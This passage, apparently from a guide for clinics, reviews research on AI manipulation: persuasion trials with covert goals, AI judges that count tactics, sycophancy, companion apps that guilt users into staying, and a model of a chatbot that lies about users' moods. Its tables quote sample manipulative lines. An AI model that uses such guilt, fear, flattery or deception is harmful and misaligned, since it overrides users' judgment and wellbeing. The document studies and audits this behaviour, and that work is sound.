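They also warn against training models to match the polls. A model could move people in the same direction as the polls by other means, such as flattery, and still score well. The polls also have weaknesses. Somebody has to choose the briefing material, results go out of date, and a model with better information might be right to move people the other way.

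No one has held a deliberative poll on when to go home after hip surgery, but a group of clinics could run something similar. They could give patients balanced information and an unhurried hour with a surgeon, a physiotherapist and former patients who had chosen differently, then record how their preferences changed. The clinics could compare this with the change after an ordinary conversation with the bedside system. Hewitt and colleagues regard a difference as especially worrying when it benefits the company behind the model. If most patients wanted another week after the discussions but wanted to go home after talking to the system, a clinic that needs the beds would have to explain the difference.

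## Testing for manipulation

A system's persuasive power does not show whether it manipulates people, because an honest system with a strong case should change many minds and a system that lies clumsily to every patient may change none.

Imagine a clinic tries out two systems, each on 100 patients who don't want to do their physiotherapy. The first uses guilt or false urgency in 1% of its replies and persuades 25 patients, mostly by explaining what the exercise is for. The second uses such tactics in 30% of its replies and persuades 5 patients. If the clinic counted only changed minds, it would worry more about the first system, even though that system persuaded patients mostly by explaining. Counting only tactics could also mislead the clinic if the first system's few manipulative replies were lies about falls that frightened nearly everyone who heard them.

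Propensity and efficacy need separate tests. Propensity is a guide to process harm. Efficacy is a rougher guide to outcome harm, because people can change their minds for the better.

### How Google DeepMind set up its trials

The trials by Akbulut and colleagues, published in March 2026, measured both propensity and efficacy. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, covering three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India.

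In the policy studies, each participant considered one national question, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements. In one pair, the first sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the second was slower and had few side effects.

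About a third of the participants were in the control group and turned over the one-sided information cards on a screen. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which always had a covert goal. For one group, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, as an operator who sets out to manipulate people might. For the other, they gave it the goal without any tactics and told it not to make up information or deceive anyone, which imitates an operator who merely sets a sales target.

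Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. People who started on the opposite side counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of 50. People who started on the promoted side, or at exactly 50, counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

Participants then had two chances to act on their view. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and give some or all of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra bonus on their chosen investments. In the health studies, they could ask to see a health adviser and spend part of their bonus on a trial supply of the supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements did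 not exist.

### Reading an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues report most of their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. If 30 of 100 people change sides after talking to an AI system, and 18 of 100 change sides without it, the odds are 30/70 and 18/82, and the odds ratio is about 1.95.

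Odds with the AI: 30 ÷ 70 = 0.429

Odds without it: 18 ÷ 82 = 0.220

Odds ratio: 0.429 ÷ 0.220 = 1.95

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the AI made no difference. Where the odds ratio was 1.95, people were only 1.67 times as likely to change sides (30% compared with 18%). The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of the percentages widens as the outcome becomes more common. In the finance studies, 65% of people changed sides after talking to the model told to manipulate them, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. They were less than twice as likely to change sides, but the odds ratio is 3.44, so a reviewer should always ask for the percentages too.

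Small groups also make an odds ratio very uncertain. With 100 people in each group, the 95% range around 1.95 runs from about 1.0 to 3.8, so the AI may have made almost no difference or a very large one. In DeepMind's trials, each figure for changing sides came from groups of roughly 500 people.

### Different results in finance, policy and health

The following are the percentages of people starting on the opposite side who changed sides, calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

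| Subject | Cards | Model with a covert goal | Model with a covert goal and orders to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance and public policy, the model changed more minds than the cards did, whether it was told to manipulate people or only given a covert goal, and the effects of the two instructions did not clearly differ. In health, it clearly did better than the cards only when told to manipulate. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted supplement, the model with only a covert goal strengthened the view of 50%, compared with 58% for the cards.

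One likely reason for this odd result is that the health cards were unusually persuasive. The researchers presented them as reviews by people who had tried the supplements, whereas the finance cards summarised analysts' opinions and the policy cards summarised search results. The model also seems to have discussed health poorly. With only a covert goal, it scored 2.8 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, against 4.3 on public policy, and participants found it repetitive. The researchers suspect that its safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, we can infer little from the result about a model with weaker safeguards or more material to draw on.

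The model had less effect on what people did with their money. In finance, 62% of people staked some of their bonus after talking to the model when it had been told to manipulate them, and 60% did when it had been given only a goal, compared with 52% after reading the cards. In public policy, about 15% donated after either kind of conversation and 12% after reading the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. In health, the model did not clearly change how many people gave up money for a supplement.

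The results also varied by country, with a clear difference in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action in the health and policy studies, although fewer of them strengthened their views. A change in ratings therefore does not reliably predict what people will do.

### Counting tactics

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues used an AI judge, a language model that reads each reply and labels the tactics in it. They ran it only on the public policy conversations because they had checked its accuracy only on that subject. It looked for eight tactics, which they chose from their earlier work with advice from outside experts. The examples here are invented.

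| Tactic | What a bedside system might say |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "Your daughter gave up her holiday for this." |
| Appeal to fear, by exaggerating or inventing a danger | "People who miss a day often never walk again." |
| Othering and maligning, or blaming another group unfairly | "The night staff only want a quiet shift." |
| Doubt about the people and sources around her | "Your sister doesn't understand your case." |
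| Doubt about her own perception | "Are you sure you're remembering that properly?" |
| False promise | "Do this today and you'll be dancing by Christmas." |
| Pressure to conform | "Everyone else on the ward has agreed." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "I need an answer before the nurse comes back." |

When the researchers told the model to use such tactics, the judge found at least one in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, maligning other groups and appeals to guilt.

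If the tactics occurred at random in 8.8% of replies, about 37% of conversations with five replies would contain at least one. The model had instructions not to deceive anyone, and nobody had asked it to manipulate. An operator who only sets a target for persuading people can therefore also get some manipulation.

The extra tactics seem to have achieved little. The model used them more than three times as often when it was told to manipulate people as when it was given only the goal, but the share of people who changed sides was 49%, compared with 46%. Participants didn't seem to mind the tactics either, rating the model's helpfulness at 4.24 out of 5 when it was told to manipulate and 4.25 when it was not. A patient satisfaction survey would therefore probably not detect the difference.

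People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on other sources. Akbulut and colleagues revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data, and they did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made. The correlations also don't show whether the tactics caused these differences. A model may try guilt mainly on people who are already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. To test whether guilt works, researchers would have to randomly assign which conversations contain it.

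### How far to trust an AI judge

Even an accurate judge can give a misleading rate of manipulation when manipulation is rare. Suppose 5% of a system's replies are manipulative, and an AI judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 replies, the judge would on average catch 45 of the 50 manipulative ones and wrongly flag 47.5 of the other 950.

Reported rate = (45 + 47.5) ÷ 1,000 = 9.25%

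The judge reports nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the replies it flags are harmless. An auditor who knows how often the judge makes each kind of error can correct the total:

True rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the corrected rate is (9.25 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 5%. The correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 8% instead of 5%, the same 9.25% result would mean that only about 1.5% of replies were manipulative. A judge that checks for eight tactics separately also has eight chances to raise a false alarm on each reply. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, and the errors were unrelated, nearly 8% of harmless replies would get at least one flag.

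Akbulut and colleagues tested their judge on clear examples that experts had labelled. It caught 93.8% of the tactics, and 92.8% of its flags were correct. On a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57.3% of the time.

The human raters may have been wrong in some of these cases. In a small sample, experts agreed with the judge more than with the ordinary raters, which the researchers took as a sign that the judge applied a more stable standard. But on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts' agreement was only 0.15 with the judge and slightly below zero with the ordinary raters. Such low agreement suggests that the definitions do not settle borderline cases, whoever applies them. Training doesn't remove the problem, since two trained raters who labelled 98 messages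 for Shen and colleagues chose the same tactic for 55% of them.

Comparisons between two versions of a system are more reliable than the rates themselves, provided the judge makes similar errors on both. Akbulut and colleagues also ran a version of the model that simply helped simulated participants decide, and the judge flagged only 1.9% of its replies. False alarms at that rate could not account for the 8.8%, although a model arguing a case probably produces more borderline sentences.

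A clinic that uses an AI judge should have people read a random sample of the replies from its own wards. The sample has to include replies the judge did not flag, or the clinic won't learn what the judge misses.

### Hidden goals in everyday advice

Participants in DeepMind's trials either read slanted cards or talked to a model with a covert goal. No group talked to a model that was only trying to help, so the trials can't separate the effect of the covert goal from the effect of having a conversation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) included such a group.

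In one study, 233 people imagined themselves in somebody else's position in three situations. Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others considered emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that might not exist, one that cost more than the budget, and a cheap one with a subscription that made it expensive later. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

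Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the model tried to help them. A second version had a hidden goal. Its instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. A third version had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

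In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second version and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial situations, they did so in 59.6% of cases with the third version. For the second version and the helpful one, the paper reports 62.3% and 35.8% in its abstract but 61.4% and 28.3% in its results. The gap is large in both sets of figures. But many people made bad financial choices even with the helpful version, and without that control group the hidden goal would have seemed to cause all the bad choices.

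Giving the model the list of strategies did not clearly increase harmful choices, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial situations, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the model had the list, compared with 13.2% when it had only the goal. In the emotional situations, fewer than 10% did so in either group. Most people in every group found the model helpful.

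In the emotional situations, the model with the list tried to be pleasant in 45.8% of its replies, a tactic Sabour and colleagues call pleasure induction, and used guilt in only 5.1%. DeepMind's list of eight tactics doesn't include pleasantness, charm or flattery, so a judge working from it could miss much of this behaviour. For example, a bedside system that praises a patient every evening before suggesting that she stay another week could pass a test based on that list.

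Shen and colleagues created a dataset called PUPPET to study hidden goals in ordinary advice. Each of 1,035 people in the United States and Britain chose a question they might plausibly ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Four of the six versions of GPT-4o combined a hidden goal with manipulative tactics. The goal was harmful in two of these, such as making a lonely person depend on the chatbot, and meant to benefit the user in the other two. The remaining two versions had no hidden goal. Participants rated a related statement before and after the conversation, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

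A harmful goal roughly doubled the odds that people moved towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). The researchers scored every conversation with methods from earlier research for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had no clear link with how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, correlated only weakly with belief change (0.14).

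This comparison used the size of the change regardless of direction, so someone driven away by a clumsy guilt trip counted the same as someone won over by it. That could hide a real effect of the tactics. The result still shows that counting tactics is no substitute for measuring belief.

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to read the conversations and predict each person's final rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, missed by 14.3 points on average. People's ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, so always predicting no change would have been only slightly less accurate. For now, measuring how much a system changes people's beliefs requires asking them.

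### When the user argues back

Some tactics may appear only when the user challenges the system. In a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (Stackpole, 2026, *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*), participants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Seventy-two of them tried to check the model's answers, in conversations containing 4,339 prompts, according to Walsh in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

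When the consultants questioned a recommendation, the model first gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. If they still objected, it combined claims about its credibility, more arguments and friendly talk of "we". In one reply, it apologised for the confusion, then suggested that the consultant had failed to provide any financial data. The researchers call this escalation "persuasion bombing".

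The education writer Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. A business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor's criticism. This is a fair objection to treating every defence as manipulation, since people who ask for justification should expect some. It is weaker where the model was wrong or answered a factual question with flattery. The study is evidence of propensity more than efficacy, because the tactics in the replies don't show how many consultants a plainer chatbot would have convinced.

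*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found the opposite fault. Models sided with the challenger 56.1% of the time on average when they faced a full counterargument, and 84.5% of the time after one kind of casual challenge. They were also more likely to accept a counterargument when a user made it in conversation than when they compared the two positions as a neutral judge.

A bedside system could fail by pressuring a patient or by giving in to her too easily. If she says she has already taken her evening tablet, it might wear her down until she takes a second one, or it might agree with her when its records show she hasn't. A tester should therefore challenge the system both when it is right and when it is wrong, sometimes with a good reason and sometimes by merely insisting. The system should change its answer when given a good reason and politely keep it when the tester merely insists. If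 it doesn't know, it should say so and call a nurse.

### Benchmarks and simulated users

A benchmark is a standard set of test prompts with a method of scoring the replies. Developers can run one on every new version of a model, whereas testing each version on thousands of people would be too expensive. DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues published in 2025, tests for manipulative design patterns, including sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking. It could show a clinic that an update made its model more flattering. But Akbulut and colleagues class it among the benchmarks that test a single turn, so it can't detect influence that builds up over weeks. It also can't show whether users believe the flattery.

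*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) covers longer conversations. An AI judge rates from 0 to 100 how much the model's latest message tries to persuade the user, whether or not it succeeds and whether or not the belief it argues for is true. This is a good test of whether a model will argue for something harmful. But an honest argument can score as highly as a guilt trip, so a high score doesn't by itself indicate manipulation.

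Shen and colleagues list manipulation-detection datasets drawn from film dialogue, reality television and court transcripts. Film characters often manipulate one another in ways the audience is supposed to notice, so a detector developed on such scenes might miss manipulation by a courteous AI system that mentions only one of two treatments.

Simulated users let researchers test longer conversations cheaply and try things that would be unethical with real people. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play participants who knew a lot or a little about the subject and who were easy or hard to convince. The judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate, and in 22.3% when it was given only a covert goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real participants, probably because simulated people behave differently in conversation.

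The two conditions ranked in the same order with real and simulated people, which suggests that simulations can help compare versions of a system. A clinic could also use simulations to see how the system responds to a terrified or confused patient before real patients use it. However, it should not present the rate measured in simulation as a prediction of the rate among real patients.

### How a test can mislead

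A vendor could follow DeepMind's method carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion about a bedside system by testing it on the wrong subject. When Gemini was given only a covert goal, its odds ratio for getting people to change sides was 3.05 in finance and 0.79 in health. A ratio below 1 means that fewer people changed sides than with the cards. A vendor that tested the system only on questions about supplements might judge it harmless and then let it discuss buying a stairlift. Deciding when to go home involves health, money and family, and may resemble none of the three subjects tested. The trials also used only written conversation, so they did not test a system that speaks, chooses songs or holds back a daughter's message until evening.

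The people in a test may be very different from the clinic's patients. Participants in the PUPPET study had an average age of 42, and 72% used AI frequently or daily. Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported a physical or mental health condition or were having treatment, which was a reasonable way to protect participants but would have excluded every patient in the clinic. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future research.

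The choice of control group can make the same system look dangerous or safe. In the health studies, the model told to manipulate changed the minds of 55% of people, an odds ratio of 1.42 compared with the unusually persuasive cards. If those cards had been only as persuasive as the finance cards, the same 55% would have given a ratio of 2.26. A vendor who wanted a reassuring result could compare its system with a very persuasive leaflet. A clinic should ask for at least two control groups, one that reads balanced information and one that talks to the same model without a hidden goal.

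The stakes in these experiments were low, and researchers can't lie to patients about their recovery to find out how they would respond in a serious decision. With patients' consent, a clinic can instead record what they want before they discuss such a decision with the system, check the conversation for manipulative tactics, and have a nurse ask them afterwards what changed their minds.

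## Checking for emotional pressure in a continuing relationship

In most of the trials described so far, people talked to a model once, for about ten minutes. A single session can't show effects that develop over repeated use. A patient who hears the same voice every day for three weeks may become attached to it. The system accumulates details about her life, and she may start leaving decisions to it that she used to discuss with her daughter. Her mood and friendships may change too slowly for anyone to notice from one day to the next.

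### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025), researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of one open model using a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations at a chosen strength. The warmest version joked, professed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned which version each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could see their earlier conversations.

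In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. A developer who relied on first impressions would overestimate how much people would like the warm version a month later.

Participants grew more attached to the model even as they found it less appealing. People with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average over the month. This sadness increased in every group, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Yet they felt less understood by the model as the weeks went by. At the end, 44% chose to send it a goodbye, which took extra time. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 people who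 had talked to the model only once.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's responses changed. About 23% liked the model less over time but felt sadder about leaving it, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that giving people a warm version instead of a cold one adds one such person for every 23 users. Personal conversations with a warm version add one for every 11 users, compared with political conversations with a cold version. This pattern falls well short of a diagnosis of addiction, and the 23% includes people who had used the cold versions.

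Warm versions slightly improved people's mood just after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but after a month they had made no clear difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. People who had discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations), but no worse than people who had talked to the model only once. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed opportunity more than direct harm, although people were not randomly assigned to the studies.

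Most of the effects peaked at moderate warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. On a warmth scale from −1 to +1, attachment was strongest at 0.5, and typical models released in 2025 scored about 0.3. Making a very warm system slightly less warm could therefore make people more attached to it.

### Other trials lasting days or weeks

Memory made surprisingly little difference in the four-week trial. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the effect of memory again with 992 people who discussed their relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had no information about them, another's was given summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's was given a profile drawn from a questionnaire. People felt closer to the model each day and became more willing to take its advice. Closeness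 grew at about the same rate in all three groups, so repetition seems to have mattered more than memory.

After the five days, people in the first two groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. Those whose model had the questionnaire profile did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts, perhaps because a model that draws on a form seems more like a machine. The trial had no comparison group that didn't use AI, so it can't establish that the conversations caused the drop. The rate at which people disclosed personal details also grew faster among those whose model remembered them. A model might use such details to steer people, but neither trial tested this, because neither team told the model to do so.

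In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. According to a related report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the team registered its questions about loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use before the study began.

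By the end, people were slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. All of them had used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage faded among heavy users. The expressive voice led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), so adjusting for time can distort the comparison even though people were randomly assigned.

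The trial's most worrying result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the trial is no better than a survey at showing cause. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have talked more.

Short-term relief from loneliness is the best-supported benefit of AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, and better than watching YouTube. Over a week of daily use, the relief recurred each day but did not build up. In another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day helped more than texting a chatbot, although those pairs had first met briefly face to face. In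 a six-week trial, students given a wellness companion improved in well-being and felt more connected to their university, compared with students who did not get the app. In a survey of users of the companion app Replika, 3% said it had helped stop them from taking their own lives. The survey can't show what would have happened without the app, but anyone designing restrictions should take such answers into account.

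People who chat with a companion chatbot don't necessarily withdraw from others. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The two groups did not clearly differ in loneliness or social health. After one week and after two, the chatbot users wanted social contact more than the word-game players did. The chatbot may have encouraged them to seek company, or it may have left them wanting more of it.

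### What to record over several weeks

A clinic can borrow most of its measures from these trials. It should collect the first answers before the patient starts using the system, so that it can compare later answers with them.

| What to record | How and when | What should prompt a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | A rating before and after a conversation, and again the next morning | Conversations cheer her up, but her mornings get worse from week to week |
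| Loneliness | A short standard questionnaire at the start and every two weeks | She is lonelier and uses the system more |
| Contact with people | Visits, calls and answered messages each week, and how much she enjoyed them | She has less contact or enjoys it less |
| Ease of stopping | How she feels when a conversation ends, and how the system replies to "goodnight" | She feels guilty, or needs several attempts to end the conversation |
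| Decisions handed over | Which decisions she discussed with the system, and whom else she asked | She stops asking anyone else or can't explain her choice |

A nurse, rather than the system, should ask these questions. The last row needs attention from the first day. Akbulut and colleagues cite research by Luettgau and others in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a single 20-minute conversation.

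A bad trend may have a cause other than the system, such as the patient's daughter going abroad. With the patient's agreement, the clinic could check this by having the system keep its replies short and neutral in randomly chosen weeks, then comparing those weeks with the rest.

### When the user says goodbye

A tester can check how a system handles the end of a conversation without involving any patients. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and labelled them by hand.

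In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time. One app is not enough to prove that the business model explains the difference, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them.

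De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and said goodbye when told to. The companion replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of the tactics, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average stay after goodbye |
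|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is too soon to leave | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Claiming to be hurt or in need | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Demanding an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Describing physical restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds |
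| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the conversation | 3% | Not tested |
| Ordinary farewell | "Goodbye and take care." | Not applicable | 16 seconds |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14-fold, is closer to the rise in messages (from 0.23 to 3.6 per person) than to the rise in time, which was about sixfold at most.

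People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The hint that they would miss something made them curious, and several of the other tactics made them angry enough to write back. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, and in about three-quarters of them people repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, even when the companion had just described grabbing their arm.

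An extra minute of chat does little harm, and the participants may not have needed to leave, since they stopped when the researchers told them to. Delaying a patient who says goodnight because she needs to sleep does more harm, and it could happen every night.

The hint of something more to say kept people longest and also annoyed them least. When 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges, their average intention to quit such an app was 43 out of 100 after the hint, not clearly different from 46 after a neutral farewell. It was 74 after the restraint message and 70 after the needy one. An operator that waits for complaints would therefore probably catch the crude tactics and miss the most effective one. The hint also worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after fifteen minutes, so a tester can look for it without first building up a long relationship.

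### Companions that seem to need care

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, September 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who, as young adults, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions that lasted for months. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. When one man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him. Another woman's AI boyfriend blocked her after arguments, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. When a third woman tried to break up with her companion, it threatened to kill itself.

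Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that people act in the product's interest and not their own. Some older examples involve no AI, such as a decline button that implies the user is letting someone down.

A study of sixteen volunteers, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, can't show how common this is. Chen and Hiniker also describe the companions as designed to hold on to their users, but a chat log isn't enough to tell whether a company chose that behaviour. The companion that threatened suicide, for example, was a character that another user had based on a mentally ill character in a book. The operator still has to stop such threats, but the remedy may be to limit role-play in one case and to change the training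 reward in another.

De Freitas suggests why simulated need might work. In attachment theory, people have one set of motives for seeking comfort when they are distressed and another for giving comfort when someone else seems distressed. A companion that comforts its user and also claims to need her could engage both. Leaving it would then mean losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to be suffering. People whose children have grown up or whose pets have died might be especially responsive, because they have fewer others to look after.

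The goodbye experiments give this hypothesis little support. Of the five messages, the needy one kept people for the shortest time, and guilt did not explain why anyone stayed. But participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes, and few people feel responsible for a stranger that quickly. De Freitas predicts that simulated need will hold people more strongly the more attached they are. A second prediction is that feeling responsible for the companion will help to explain why some users see less of other people, even after researchers account for how much comfort they get from it. Both predictions still need testing. Researchers could test the first by comparing a needy goodbye with an ordinary one on the first day and again, with different people, after three weeks. If the hypothesis is right, the difference between the two goodbyes should be larger after three weeks.

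Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classed as relevant to teenagers. Some posters described guilt, obligation and grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. People with strong feelings are more likely to post, so this is evidence that such reactions occur, but not of how common they are or what causes them. It suggests that reminding a patient that she is talking to a machine may not be enough to stop her worrying about it.

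### Flattering advice

A system can also influence people emotionally by agreeing with them. Suppose the patient has quarrelled with her daughter about a second medical opinion and asks the system who was right. If it takes her side, she will probably feel better, but she may be less likely to ring her daughter.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

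In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or an unflattering model. Those with the flattering model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The flattering model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain these differences. People also trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers 9% higher in quality. In an earlier experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute, and the effects were larger.

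Some of this difference may have come from the unflattering model. In the experiment with imagined disputes, its reply agreed with the forum that the person was wrong, and criticism can change minds too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering model with a neutral one that gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering model did not lead them to blame the other person more than the neutral one did. Both teams measured what people thought or intended, so nobody yet knows how many apologies flattery prevents.

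Ibrahim and colleagues then followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging model, and others used no AI. Users of the flattering model ended up less satisfied with their real social contact than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They spent just as much time with other people, so a clinic that only counted social visits would miss the change. They also felt almost as well understood by the model as by the people in their lives, although it had no memory of earlier conversations.

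A difference of 0.19 points is small, but people may seek out the flattery that causes it. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three kinds of model without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging model more often praised its objective advice.

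A developer that trains on users' approval can produce such a model by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Its tests before release had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

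A clinic can test a system for flattery by describing the same quarrel to it in two separate conversations, once as the patient and once as the patient's daughter. If the system says the speaker was right both times, it is flattering at least one of them.

### When a support chatbot gains from lying

In *Sweet Little Lies*, Pahuja, Guo and Syed (August 2026) use a mathematical model to study when a support chatbot benefits from lying about how its user feels. In the model, the chatbot lies by telling people who are fine that they are doing badly, so that they keep talking.

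In the model, a user needs support with probability p and doesn't know whether she needs it tonight. She talks to the chatbot only if she thinks the probability is at least x. The chatbot knows how she is and earns a point whenever she talks. If p is below x, she wouldn't normally talk at all. The chatbot's best strategy is then to tell the truth whenever she needs support, and to lie on this share of the evenings when she doesn't:

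Lie rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − x) ÷ x

Suppose p is 0.3 and x is 0.6. The lie rate is then (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6), or about 0.29. Out of 100 evenings, the user needs support on 30 and is fine on 70. The chatbot says she is low on all 30 of the bad evenings and on 20 of the good ones. It is right on 60% of those 50 evenings, which is just enough to make her talk, so she talks to it on all 50. She would have talked to it on 30 evenings if its messages were honest, and on none if it sent no messages.

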